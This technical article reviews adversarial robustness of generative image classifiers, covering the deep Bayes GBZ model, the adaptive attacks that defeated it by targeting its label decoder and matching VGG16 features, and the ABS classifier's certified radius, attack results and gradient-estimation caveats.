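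Here the trade-off nearly disappeared, and the results hardly changed as Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000. They conjecture that the attack kept reaching the same "hole" in the learned density, a region near the real images where the model assigns high probability to images that it also mislabels. They suggest that, because of the squared-error likelihood, the model's manifold may be a poor approximation to the manifold of real photographs. At their conference presentation, they answered the question in the paper's title with "Yes (when you have a good generative model)". Their models of airplanes and frogs did not meet that condition.

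### More robust than what?

Li and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2019 paper that deep Bayes classifiers are "more robust than deep discriminative classifiers". The discriminative networks in that comparison had no defence beyond dropout or a latent variable. The claim is weaker than saying that deep Bayes classifiers are robust, meaning that they keep most of their accuracy against the best attack within a stated budget.

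The experiments reasonably support the claim that generative classifiers are more robust than discriminative ones at moderate perturbation budgets. Under the stronger of PGD and MIM for each model, the generative classifiers kept 23% to 38% accuracy on MNIST at 0.2, compared with 1% to 18% for the discriminative ones. On the CIFAR pair at 0.05, the generative classifiers kept 57% to 72% and the discriminative ones 0.3% to 19%. Random sampling inflated the gap, but its measured effect is too small to explain the gap on the CIFAR pair. At 0.3 on MNIST, the comparison no longer clearly favours the generative models.

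The experiments do not establish that the classifiers are robust. On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.3, every generative model's accuracy fell below 8% under one of two standard attacks, while an adversarially trained network keeps almost 89% at the same size. The CIFAR results look better, but they cover only two classes, and in all but one experiment the attacks ignored the random draws.

Li and colleagues do not claim robustness to all possible attacks, and they point out that many existing attacks were designed for discriminative networks. They also cite earlier evidence that generative models can be fragile. Spammers had long been able to evade naive Bayes filters, and other researchers had already built attacks on VAEs that model images without labels. As a remedy, they suggest a generative counterpart of adversarial training, which they did not try in this study, where the model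 also learns what attacked inputs look like. In 2020, other researchers tested GBZ again with an attack designed around its scoring procedure.

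## What attacks fitted to the classifier found

Deep Bayes was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. They chose defences that had passed peer review at a major machine-learning conference and each illustrated a different idea. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence, as Li and colleagues had. Tramèr's team still got around all of them, using only known techniques. Their paper also describes their failed attempts, so readers can follow how they found each weakness.

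They chose GBZ, the deep Bayes classifier that had looked strongest in 2019. They attacked its MNIST version and a version that classifies photographs from all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### GBZ on features from VGG16

The pixel-based models classified CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, too poorly to be worth attacking. Li and colleagues report that GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the clean test images correctly. Even PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, reached only 72.4% accuracy when used as a classifier.

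They therefore stopped modelling pixels. They downloaded VGG16, a convolutional network already trained as an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with 93.6% accuracy. They ran each image through part of it and trained the VAE-based classifiers on the numbers that came out. With $\phi(x)$ for these features, GBZ becomes

$$p(\phi(x),z,y) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(\phi(x)|z).$$

The encoder takes the features and a candidate label, passes them through two hidden layers of 1,000 units and outputs a Gaussian over 128 latent coordinates. One decoder maps $z$ back to the features and the other maps it to ten label probabilities. The scoring procedure is the same as for digits.

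Li's team tried features from VGG16's ninth convolutional layer and from its first fully connected layer, which comes after all the convolutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Features from | Clean | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.05 | MIM, 0.02 | MIM, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 alone | – | 93.6 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GBZ | Ninth convolutional layer | 91.8 | 61.1 | 38.3 | 24.2 | 43.5 | 29.1 |
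| GBY | Ninth convolutional layer | 88.3 | 66.5 | 26.6 | 3.2 | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| DBX | Ninth convolutional layer | 93.2 | 24.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| GBZ | First fully connected layer | 92.6 | 37.7 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

GBZ on convolutional features was less than two points below VGG16 in clean accuracy and considerably more accurate under attack. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031, falls between two of the budgets in the table, so GBZ's accuracy under PGD would have been between 24% and 38%, compared with less than 1% for VGG16.

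The rejection tests made the system look even stronger. The KL test, which compares the ten class probabilities with those of typical training images, flagged 93% of PGD's successful attacks on this GBZ model at a budget of 0.02 and 98% at 0.05. Given the accuracies in the table, only about 4% of images at the smaller budget and 2% at the larger were both misclassified and accepted. Li's team concluded that combining discriminative features with a generative model could give a classifier both high clean accuracy and better robustness.

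### First attempts

Tramèr and colleagues worked mainly from the released code. It combines three networks, four scoring terms for every draw, random sampling and a rejection step, so they were not surprised that standard attacks struggled. They also took it as a warning sign that accuracy in the 2019 results stayed above zero at perturbation budgets they considered unreasonably large (0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10).

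They first guessed that the four terms probably didn't matter equally, so attacking just one might be enough, and easier. They also guessed that once they had defeated the classifier, slightly adjusting the class scores would probably get past the rejection test too.

The tests used $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for longer or increasing the number of latent draws did little to strengthen the attack. A much cruder attack, which added random noise within the budget and started again whenever that failed, reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to below 50% after a few thousand trials.

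That was odd because random noise doesn't use the gradient and should be a far weaker attack than PGD. The cause was randomness in the classifier itself.

### Wrong answers without an attack

When the team repeatedly submitted one unaltered test image to the MNIST model, the model mislabelled it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker can exploit this by submitting the same image until the model gets it wrong. If the model mislabels each submission independently with a probability of 5%, the attacker has about an even chance of success within 14 submissions and a 90% chance within 45. At a probability of 10%, those numbers fall to 7 and 22.

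These rates are hard to reconcile with the 97.5% clean accuracy (an average error of 2.5%) that Li and colleagues reported for GBZ. The errors may be concentrated in some of the images, or the released model may have been noisier than the one used for the published tables.

The noise also changes what counts as a successful attack. If an attacker tries thousands of perturbations and keeps any that works once, most of them will have worked only because of an unlucky set of random draws. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial images that the classifier would get wrong on nearly every set of draws.

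### One term out of four

To test their first guess, they compared the four terms in the correct label's score with the same terms in the other labels' scores. Only the label cross-entropy, which is higher when the label decoder assigns the candidate label a lower probability, differed much. The reconstruction error, the log prior and the log encoder density were nearly the same for every label.

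The paper reports this without explaining it, but GBZ's design suggests a reason. Suppose the encoder takes $z$ almost entirely from the image and hardly responds to the candidate label. All ten candidates then get nearly the same $z$. The input decoder never receives the label, so it produces nearly the same picture ten times, and the reconstruction error is the same for every class. So are the prior and the encoder density. If $A$ stands for the sum of these three shared terms, the score of class $c$ for one draw is $A + \log p(y_c|z)$, and the softmax gives

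$$\frac{e^{A}\,p(y_c|z)}{\sum_j e^{A}\,p(y_j|z)} = p(y_c|z).$$

The input decoder has dropped out. With several draws, the shared terms still affect how much each draw counts, but they do not favour any label. The prediction is the same as running two ordinary networks, the encoder and then the label decoder.

The cross-entropy separated the classes in the trained model, but it could not have done so if the encoder had copied the candidate label into $z$. The label decoder could then have recovered the label, and the cross-entropy would have been small for all ten candidates.

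For example, if the label decoder gives the correct digit 7 a probability of 0.99 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.0001, their cross-entropies are 0.01 and 9.2. If the other three terms together favour the 7 by 0.3, the 7 leads by 9.5, and 9.2 of that lead comes from the label decoder.

### Attacking the label term

The attack that followed was ordinary PGD with a different loss. Instead of the classifier's final output, it targets the cross-entropy of the correct label $y$, averaged over draws:

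$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y|z^k), \qquad z^k \sim q(z|x+\delta,\,y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues raised $K$, the number of draws, from the default of 10 to 100 while crafting the images, which amounts to expectation over transformation. They then tested the images on the classifier with $K$ set back to 10.

This loss is much simpler than the one PGD optimized in 2019. Computing a full class score for each of the ten labels, with 100 draws each, requires decoding 1,000 images per step. The new loss requires the encoder's output for one label and 100 runs of the small label decoder. It doesn't use the input decoder or compare ten noisy scores.

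Raising this one term can change the prediction because the label decoder's ten probabilities sum to 1. Once the correct digit's probability falls below 0.1, at least one other digit must have a probability above 0.1.

The new attacks reduced accuracy to below 5% on both datasets. On MNIST, MIM had reduced it almost as far in 2019, but the KL rejection test had flagged 92% of MIM's successful attacks. The test flagged only 20% of the new attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though they were not designed to avoid it.

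These rates and the accuracies together imply that the system accepted a wrong label for at least three quarters of the digits and about 85% of the photographs. When Li and colleagues aimed their own attack at the KL test, at the smaller budget of 0.2, the system accepted a wrong label for about 5% of the digits. One likely reason for the difference is that averaging over 100 draws favours images with a stable wrong label, and stable predictions resemble those for clean images.

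### Borrowing the features of another image

Tramèr and colleagues first tried to get the remaining images past the rejection test by adding the test directly to the attack and minimising the KL divergence. This did not work, and it was slow because the divergence depends on the scores of all ten classes.

They then changed the target to the label decoder's outputs for a clean image $x_t$ from another class, and perturbed the original image until its outputs matched. This fooled the classifier and the test simultaneously 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. The technique comes from earlier work on "feature adversaries", which are images altered to reproduce another image's values at an inner layer of a network.

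An ordinary attack only has to make a wrong label the most probable. The resulting probabilities may be nearly tied or unusually lopsided, and the KL test is designed to flag such patterns. An attack that tries to match the classifier's outputs for a real photograph of a truck is aiming for probabilities that the test normally accepts.

The success of this attack led the team to a simpler one that they had overlooked. The CIFAR-10 classifier receives the features $\phi(x)$ and nothing else, so the attacker can match those:

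$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

This attack succeeded every time. If a picture of a frog has exactly the same features as a picture of a truck, the encoder gives the same Gaussian for both, the decoders produce the same outputs, and the class scores follow the same distribution. No rule that depends only on those features can tell the two pictures apart. That includes the marginal and logit tests, which use the model's estimate of how probable the features are, although the team ran the attack only against the KL test. In practice the match is approximate, but it only has to be close enough that the frog picture gets the truck's label and a normal-looking output.

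The attack's gradient passes only through VGG16 and not through the VAE, so the same altered photographs should also fool GBY or DBX if they use the same VGG16 layer. Nobody has reported testing this.

The VAE gave so little protection here because its squared error measures distances between features, while the attack budget limits only changes to the pixels. An attacker may still have to move the features about halfway towards the other class, but VGG16 can turn a pixel change of 8/255 into a very large feature change. That is also why VGG16 is easy to fool on its own.

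Li and colleagues had already warned in an appendix that, because VGG features match human vision only imperfectly, a white-box attacker might find a tiny pixel change that moves an image close to the wrong class in feature space. Their own results were consistent with this. When they put more of VGG16 in front of the generative model, by moving from the convolutional layer to the later fully connected one, GBZ's accuracy under PGD at 0.02 dropped from 38.3% to 6.1%, much closer to that of VGG16.

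A generative classifier might resist the feature-matching attack if its feature network were adversarially trained. In discussing another of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained networks are hard to attack by matching another image's outputs. But much of the resistance would then come from the adversarial training.

### Digits and the remaining ten percent

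The MNIST model works on pixels, so there is no separate feature network to attack. The same approaches still produced adversarial digits that each had a 90% probability of getting past the classifier and the KL test.

The team suspected that the missing 10% reflected the classifier's own noise, since it also fails on clean digits up to 10% of the time. To check, they fixed the random seed so that the same encoder outputs always gave the same latent draws. This did not change the model's accuracy, but it made the classifier deterministic, so an attacker could predict its behavior. They then ran PGD on the label term and stopped at the first step where the image also passed the rejection test. This attack succeeded on 100% of images.

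The randomness therefore offered little protection even while it was in place. If submissions are independent, an attacker who twice submits an image that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Generative in form

GBZ is a generative classifier by the usual definition. Researchers hoped such classifiers would resist attacks because a wrong label would explain the image badly. In the trained model, however, the quality of the explanation hardly varied with the label, so it could not protect the prediction. The prediction depended mostly on the label decoder, which used a code that an ordinary convolutional encoder had extracted from the pixels.

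GBZ's factorisation does not prevent this outcome. It removes the direct link between image and label, but the path from the image through $z$ to the label is still a chain of neural networks, and small perturbations to the image can affect the label through it. Training does not discourage this either, since the objective never compares the scores of different labels.

The 2020 attacks are strong evidence against the robustness claimed for the model they defeated. They also cast doubt on GBZ's lead over the other generative classifiers in 2019, which may have arisen only because its loss was harder to optimise. They are weak evidence against classifying by likelihood in general, because the defeated model did little of its classifying that way.

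Tramèr and colleagues say that they aimed to assess the original evaluations, and that some versions of the techniques they attacked may well improve robustness. Before publishing, they contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining team, which the paper does not name, did not reply.

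### Could a routine check have found this?

The 2019 study checked for gradient masking, mostly by comparing white-box attacks with attacks transferred from a substitute network. Tramèr and colleagues consider transfer attacks a weak comparison. In their experience, the best ones usually succeed less than half of the time, so such attacks cannot disprove a claim of robustness below roughly 50%, such as GBZ's 31% under PGD on MNIST.

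*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check. The check alters the defended network to create a two-class problem in which an adversarial example within the budget is known to exist, then runs the evaluation's own attack on the altered network. If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support any claim about the original network. In a selection of thirteen published defences, the test would have exposed inadequate evaluations of eleven.

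A test of this kind shows that an attack is inadequate but does not supply a better one. Tramèr's team concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), including two members of Tramèr's team, gave language-model agents the code of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. The best agent, using a model from early 2025, at least halved the accuracy of 11 out of 51 implementations. Another agent succeeded on 18 of 24 simplified versions written for teaching.

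The benchmark includes six of the defences from the 2020 study, but not deep Bayes. The agents at least halved the accuracy of two of the six. They did not halve the accuracy of any of several adversarially trained networks, as one would expect if those networks are really robust. However, the agents also failed on defences that human researchers had already broken.

Some of the agents' difficulties would arise with GBZ too. They gave up on certain randomised defences because repeated runs gave different outputs, which they took as a sign of errors in their own code. They never found a remedy for misleading gradients. Carlini and colleagues also found that none of the models could attack any of the 16 defences written in version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version does not contain. These results date from early 2025 and are a poor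 guide to what newer models can do.

### What the attacks did not cover

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only GBZ. The label-term attack does not apply to GFY and GBY because they have no label decoder. Their predictions must come from the reconstruction or from the class-dependent distribution of $z$, which makes them closer to the original idea of a generative classifier. They were not robust on MNIST in 2019 either, but the likelihood tests flagged nearly all of the successful attacks at a budget of 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues did not challenge that result in 2020.

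The same gap exists for GBZ on digits. The 2020 evaluation used the KL test, which the team regarded as the best of the three. In 2019, the marginal and logit tests had flagged nearly all of MIM's successes against GBZ at 0.3. An attack on the label term might trigger those two tests as well. A perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 can add about 70 to the squared error if the reconstruction does not follow it, and this lowers the image's estimated probability even when the increase is equal for all ten labels. No one has tested whether an attacker can fool GBZ on MNIST at this budget while keeping that probability normal.

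The study also left out smaller $L_\infty$ budgets and $L_2$ attacks, against which GBZ had looked especially strong in 2019. Its discussion of deep Bayes ends with questions for the reader, including whether the same attacks would work on the classifier of Schott and colleagues, which has no label decoder and does not rely on the encoder alone to find $z$.

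## One autoencoder per class, with a search at test time

In 2018, Schott and colleagues proposed analysis by synthesis (ABS), a classifier with no label decoder for an attacker to target. To label an image, ABS searches for the closest match that each digit's own decoder can produce, then picks the digit whose match is closest.

ABS is much closer than GBZ to the original idea of a generative classifier. The decoder for ones, for example, is trained only on ones, and the classifier tells the digits apart almost entirely by how well each decoder can imitate the image.

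### Scoring an image by search

Each of the ten VAEs has a latent vector with eight coordinates, compared with 64 in GBZ on MNIST. Schott and colleagues tuned this number to reach 99% accuracy on clean digits. They lowered the weight of the KL term from 10 to 1 over 50 passes through the training data.

Schott's team uses the encoders only in training, because an attacker could make them propose a poor $z$. At test time, ABS looks for the best $z$ directly. Its score for class $c$ is

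$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-G_c(z)\rVert_2^2 - D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(z,\sigma_q^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big] + C,$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder for class $c$ produces from $z$, $\sigma$ is the decoder's fixed width, and $\sigma_q$ is a fixed width for the latent code. Since $\sigma_q$ never changes, the KL term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The search therefore looks for a $z$ that reproduces the image closely and does not lie too far from the origin.

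The ELBO averages the reconstruction term over many values of $z$ around the code's mean. ABS evaluates it only at the mean, which avoids the sampling noise that made GBZ mislabel clean digits. However, the score is no longer strictly a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because the reconstruction at the mean can be better than the average around it.

Gradient descent on $z$ can get stuck in a poor local optimum, so the search has two stages. For each class, ABS tries 8,000 random latent points and keeps the best one. It then improves that point with 50 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. In eight dimensions, a grid with only three values per coordinate has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, so 8,000 random points cover the space coarsely and the gradient steps are needed to refine the best one.

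One prediction takes 80,000 random decodings and 500 gradient steps, whereas GBZ needs 100 decodings. The random points don't depend on the input, so a program can decode them once and reuse the results for every image, but it has to run the gradient steps again each time.

### Confidence on unrecognisable images

Schott and colleagues changed the softmax so that it no longer gives confident labels to images that every class explains badly:

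$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y^*(x)}+\eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c^*(x)}+\eta\big)}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the scores, and the offset $\eta$ is a small positive number. When all ten exponentials are much smaller than $\eta$, every class gets a probability of about one tenth. The offset is the same for all classes, so it changes the confidence of a prediction without changing the predicted label.

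They set $\alpha$ to 440 and $\eta$ to 0.000039, which gave a median confidence of 0.9 on clean test digits. When only one class has a noticeable exponential, the confidence is $81/90 = 0.9$ if that exponential is 80 times $\eta$. It falls to $2/11 \approx 0.18$ if the exponential equals $\eta$, and to 0.11, barely above chance, if it is a tenth of $\eta$.

To test the change, the team started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen label to at least 0.9. Both an ordinary convolutional network and the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues classified unrecognisable images with this much confidence. ABS made no such confident predictions for images far from the training data.

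The offset alone does not explain the difference, because the team also tried it on ordinary networks and saw no improvement. A logit has no upper bound, so someone optimising a noise image can push it far above any fixed offset. The exponential in ABS can be large only if the image is close to one the decoder can generate.

### Rounding the pixels

A second version, Binary ABS, uses the same trained networks but sets pixels below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1 before scoring. It also multiplies each class score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06, fitted to improve accuracy.

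Rounding erases most small changes to MNIST digits, but pixels along the edge of a stroke are often grey, and a change of 0.1 can push a pixel at 0.45 over the threshold.

In $L_2$, rounding helps the attacker. Turning a black pixel white normally takes a change of 1, but on Binary ABS a change of 0.5 has the same effect. Flipping $n$ pixels therefore takes a perturbation of $L_2$ norm $\sqrt{n}/2$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, so a norm of 1.5 allows two complete flips on ABS and nine on Binary ABS. The evaluation accounted for this by moving each changed pixel back to either its original value or the threshold, which makes the perturbation smaller without changing the prediction.

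### A radius within which no perturbation works

One can derive a distance within which ABS has no adversarial examples, because the squared error changes predictably as the image moves. Schott and colleagues derive this distance for the $L_2$ norm.

Take an image $x$ of class $y$, and let $z^*$ be the best latent point for that class. For any one rival class, the argument needs three numbers:

- $r$, the distance from $x$ to its reconstruction $G_y(z^*)$
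- $d$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the rival's decoder can produce from any $z$
- $D$, the excess prior cost of $z^*$, which is the KL term at $z^*$ minus its value at the origin, or $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z^*\rVert^2$

Now add a perturbation $\delta$ of $L_2$ length $\epsilon$. The true class can still use the old point $z^*$, and the old reconstruction is at most $r+\epsilon$ away from the new image. The search may find something better, so the true class scores at least

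$$\ell_y^*(x+\delta) \;\ge\; -\frac{(r+\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} - D + C'.$$

Everything the rival's decoder can draw was at least $d$ away from $x$ and is therefore at least $d-\epsilon$ away from $x+\delta$, provided that $\epsilon$ is smaller than $d$. The rival's prior cost cannot be lower than at the origin. Its score is therefore at most

$$\ell_c^*(x+\delta) \;\le\; -\frac{(d-\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} + C'.$$

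The constant $C'$ is the same in both lines. The true class is certain to win if its lower limit exceeds the rival's upper limit:

$$(d-\epsilon)^2-(r+\epsilon)^2 > 2\sigma^2 D.$$

The left side factors into $(d-r-2\epsilon)(d+r)$, and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the safe radius

$$\epsilon < \frac{d-r}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2 D}{d+r}.$$

Suppose $r = 2$, $d = 6$, $D = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$. The radius is $4/2 - 3/8 = 1.625$. At that distance, the rival's squared error is at least $4.375^2 \approx 19.14$ and the true class's is at most $3.625^2 \approx 13.14$. The gap is therefore at least 6, which is exactly the required $2\sigma^2 D$.

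The first term of the radius is half the difference between the image's distances to the two reconstructions. An attacker who moves the image straight from one reconstruction towards the other has to move it that far. The second term corrects for digits written in an unusual style, whose latent points lie far from the origin. With nine rival classes, the guaranteed radius is the smallest of the nine results, or zero if any is negative.

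The preprint's final formula for the radius does not follow from these steps. It adds $d$ where the algebra gives $d^2$, leaves out $\sigma$, and subtracts the KL term at the origin instead of adding it. With that KL term and the constants set to zero, the printed formula would give 0.06 for the example instead of 1.625. The preceding inequalities do lead to the radius above, so this may be only a printing error, but it leaves some doubt about how the team computed its numbers.

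The mean guaranteed radius over the MNIST test set is 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. For comparison, the paper cites a mean guarantee of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained in 2017 for a network with 99% accuracy. A radius of 0.69 is too small to cover an attacker who turns a single black pixel white, which is an $L_2$ change of 1.

For $L_\infty$, the same idea works pixel by pixel. If the true class's reconstruction is off by $a_i$ at pixel $i$, the worst perturbation raises the squared error there to $(|a_i|+\epsilon)^2$. If a rival class's reconstruction is off by $b_i$, the perturbation can shrink that error to $(|b_i|-\epsilon)^2$, or to zero if $|b_i|$ is below $\epsilon$. No simple formula gives the $\epsilon$ at which the two totals are equal, so Schott and colleagues found it numerically, with a median of 0.06. The preprint has a faulty line here too, because its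 term for the effect on the true class is never negative, as if the perturbation could only improve the reconstruction. If the computation followed the printed line, 0.06 is too high.

### What the guarantee asks of the search

The derivation assumes that the search finds the true optimum, and a failure matters in two places.

One problem is that the search over latent points may miss the nearest rival image, which would make the computed $d$, and therefore the radius, too large. If the true $d$ in the example were 5 instead of 6, the radius would be $1.5 - 3/7 \approx 1.07$, about a third less than the 1.625 calculated.

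The other is the prediction itself. The argument relies on the old point $z^*$ remaining available after the attack, but ABS starts a new search on the perturbed image and has no record of $z^*$. If that search finds a worse point, the true class can score below its supposed minimum. The guarantee therefore applies to an ideal ABS that always finds the best $z$, and an attacker could in principle look for perturbations that make the search fail. A failed search for a rival class doesn't hurt the prediction at prediction time, since it only lowers the rival's score.

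Schott and colleagues say they assume that the search finds the optimum. They argue that this holds closely in practice because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions, and because they sample it by brute force before gradient descent. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the mean radius varied by only about 0.005. This agreement is reassuring but does not prove that the runs found the optimum, because all ten could miss the same small region. That seems unlikely to happen often with eight latent coordinates, but for a model with a hundred, 8,000 random points would be far too few to support the same argument.

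### The attacks

The guaranteed radius is less than half the $L_2$ budget of 1.5 used in the evaluation, so the claims about that budget rely on attack results. Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks, took the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image, and computed accuracies from those perturbations.

Several attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack, which the team devised for $L_0$, adds salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) until the label changes. It then goes through the changed pixels repeatedly, restoring those it can while keeping the image misclassified, until it can restore no more. The team used plain Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise as baselines.

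The transfer attacks scaled each perturbation from the substitute network to find the smallest version that fooled the target. The gradient attacks included FGSM, MIM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which the paper treats as another name for PGD. They also included DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps to the nearest boundary.

The results table has no entries for direct gradient attacks on ABS. The team instead ran gradient attacks with numerical estimates of the gradient, changing one pixel at a time and recording how the output moved. With 784 pixels, each estimate takes at least 784 extra classifications, and each classification runs ten searches. They repeated the attacks with several step sizes.

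The last attack, Latent Descent, exploits the structure of ABS:

1. For the current image $x_t$, find the best latent point in each class and pick the highest-scoring wrong class.
2. Take that class's reconstruction of the image, $\tilde{x}$.
3. Move the image 1% of the way towards it, $x_{t+1} = 0.99\,x_t + 0.01\,\tilde{x}$.
4. Repeat until the classifier changes its label.
5. Search within the last step for the exact point of change, and then along the line back to the original image for a smaller perturbation.

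If $\tilde{x}$ stayed fixed, the image would reach the halfway point after 69 steps. In practice $\tilde{x}$ also moves, because the rival's decoder produces better imitations as the image comes closer.

### Results on MNIST

The comparison included four other classifiers: an ordinary convolutional network, the same architecture trained and tested on rounded images, a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares the input with every training image, and the network that Madry and colleagues released. The table gives accuracy in percent against all attacks combined, followed by the median size of the smallest successful perturbation. If a classifier mislabels an image without any attack, the perturbation size for that image counts as zero.

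| | Plain network | Network on rounded images | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.1 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Accuracy, $L_2$ 1.5 | 8 | 3 | 53 | 35 | 39 | 80 |
| Accuracy, $L_\infty$ 0.3 | 0 | 64 | 22 | 88 | 77 | 8 |
| Accuracy, $L_0$ 12 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 82 | 78 |
| Median $L_2$ | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
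| Median $L_\infty$ | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Median $L_0$ (pixels) | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 36 | 22 |

ABS is by far the most robust model in $L_2$, the norm that its squared error measures. The nearest-neighbour classifier comes second, ahead of adversarial training, although it is the least accurate on clean digits. ABS and the nearest-neighbour classifier both compare distances between images, which suggests that much of their $L_2$ robustness comes from that comparison.

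Under $L_\infty$ attacks, plain ABS does almost as badly as the undefended network. Its 8% accuracy is close to that of the deep Bayes model GFY, which has the same factorisation, under PGD at this budget. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, also describes the $L_\infty$ robustness of ABS as very low.

The squared error is a likely reason. Suppose the image equals the true class's reconstruction, and the rival's reconstruction differs from it by $h$ at some pixel. That pixel adds $h^2$ to the true class's lead. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.3 can reduce the lead by up to $0.6h$, which is more than $h^2$ whenever $h$ is below 0.6. Pixels where the two reconstructions differ only slightly therefore help the attacker more than the classifier. VAE decoders tend to produce soft edges, so there are many such pixels.

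Binary ABS keeps 77% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks, but most of this comes from rounding, since the ordinary network on rounded images already keeps 64%. The generative model adds the other 13 points. Without rounding, it scores 8%, against the ordinary network's zero. The same review points out that Binary ABS can only be used on greyscale images, so its $L_\infty$ result is little evidence of robustness on photographs.

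Whether Binary ABS or adversarial training does better in $L_\infty$ depends on the budget. The adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 0.3, where its accuracy is 88%, compared with 77% for Binary ABS. Its accuracy falls quickly above 0.3, and its median of 0.34 is lower than Binary ABS's 0.44. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their model, so they prefer the median, which doesn't require choosing a budget.

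The adversarially trained network has the worst $L_0$ result. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half of the test images, compared with nine for the plain network. It does somewhat better than the plain network in $L_2$. In the abstract of the conference version, Schott and colleagues state their claim of overfitting more carefully, saying that the network is less robust than undefended networks in $L_0$ and still highly susceptible to $L_2$ perturbations.

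The $L_0$ figures are less reliable than the others because they come from only two kinds of attack, salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise Attack. Both start by changing random pixels, and the Pointwise Attack then only undoes some of those changes. An attack that chose its pixels deliberately might fool any of the six classifiers with fewer changed pixels.

### How much depended on one attack

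Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), proposed PGD as a universal "first-order adversary", meaning the strongest attack that relies on local gradient information. But such an attack can overstate robustness outside the norm used in training, as it did for their own network. At a budget of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy against the $L_2$ version of BIM and 37% against the Boundary Attack, which never computes a gradient. Madry's team had reported a median $L_2$ perturbation of more than 5 for this network, which the Boundary Attack reduced to 1.4.

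No single attack was strongest against every model. Against ABS in $L_2$, the strongest single attacks were the Boundary Attack and DeepFool with estimated gradients, which each lowered accuracy to 83%. All attacks combined lowered it to 80%. Latent Descent, the attack built for ABS, was weaker than these general-purpose attacks and lowered accuracy only to 85%. The gap was larger on Binary ABS, where accuracy was 97% under Latent Descent and 41% under DeepFool with estimated gradients. Binary ABS rounds each pixel, so the smooth changes Latent Descent makes have no effect until a pixel crosses the rounding threshold.

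For each class, Schott and colleagues picked an image at random and showed the smallest $L_2$ adversarial perturbation that any attack had found. The perturbations for the plain network are almost invisible. Those for the adversarially trained network are visible but make little sense to a person. For ABS, the perturbed digits tend to look halfway between the original class and the wrong one, as expected when an attack has to move the image towards another class's reconstruction. Random selection makes these examples more convincing than hand-picked ones, but the paper reports no experiment in which people labelled them.

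### The missing gradients

The main reason to doubt the 80% figure is that the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, which Schott and colleagues concede may give the model an unfair advantage. ABS computes each score by searching over thousands of points and then running 50 optimisation steps, and none of the attacks differentiated through that procedure.

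The team attacked the plain network with both exact and estimated gradients, so their table shows roughly how much weaker an attack is when it uses estimated ones. The budgets are 1.5 in $L_2$ and 0.3 in $L_\infty$.

| Attack on the plain network | Accuracy, exact gradients | Accuracy, estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| FGM (FGSM for $L_2$) | 48% | 42% |
| DeepFool, $L_2$ | 18% | 30% |
| BIM, $L_2$ | 13% | 37% |
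| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 4% | 21% |
| DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 0% | 0% |
| BIM, $L_\infty$ | 0% | 37% |
| MIM, $L_\infty$ | 0% | 36% |

Estimating the gradients made the iterative attacks much weaker in most cases, even though this network's real gradients are usable. The median perturbation hardly changed, so the estimates probably worked well on most images and failed completely on the rest. If they fail in a similar way on ABS, its measured accuracy under attack is too high by an unknown amount. The attacks that need no gradients limit this error but do not remove it.

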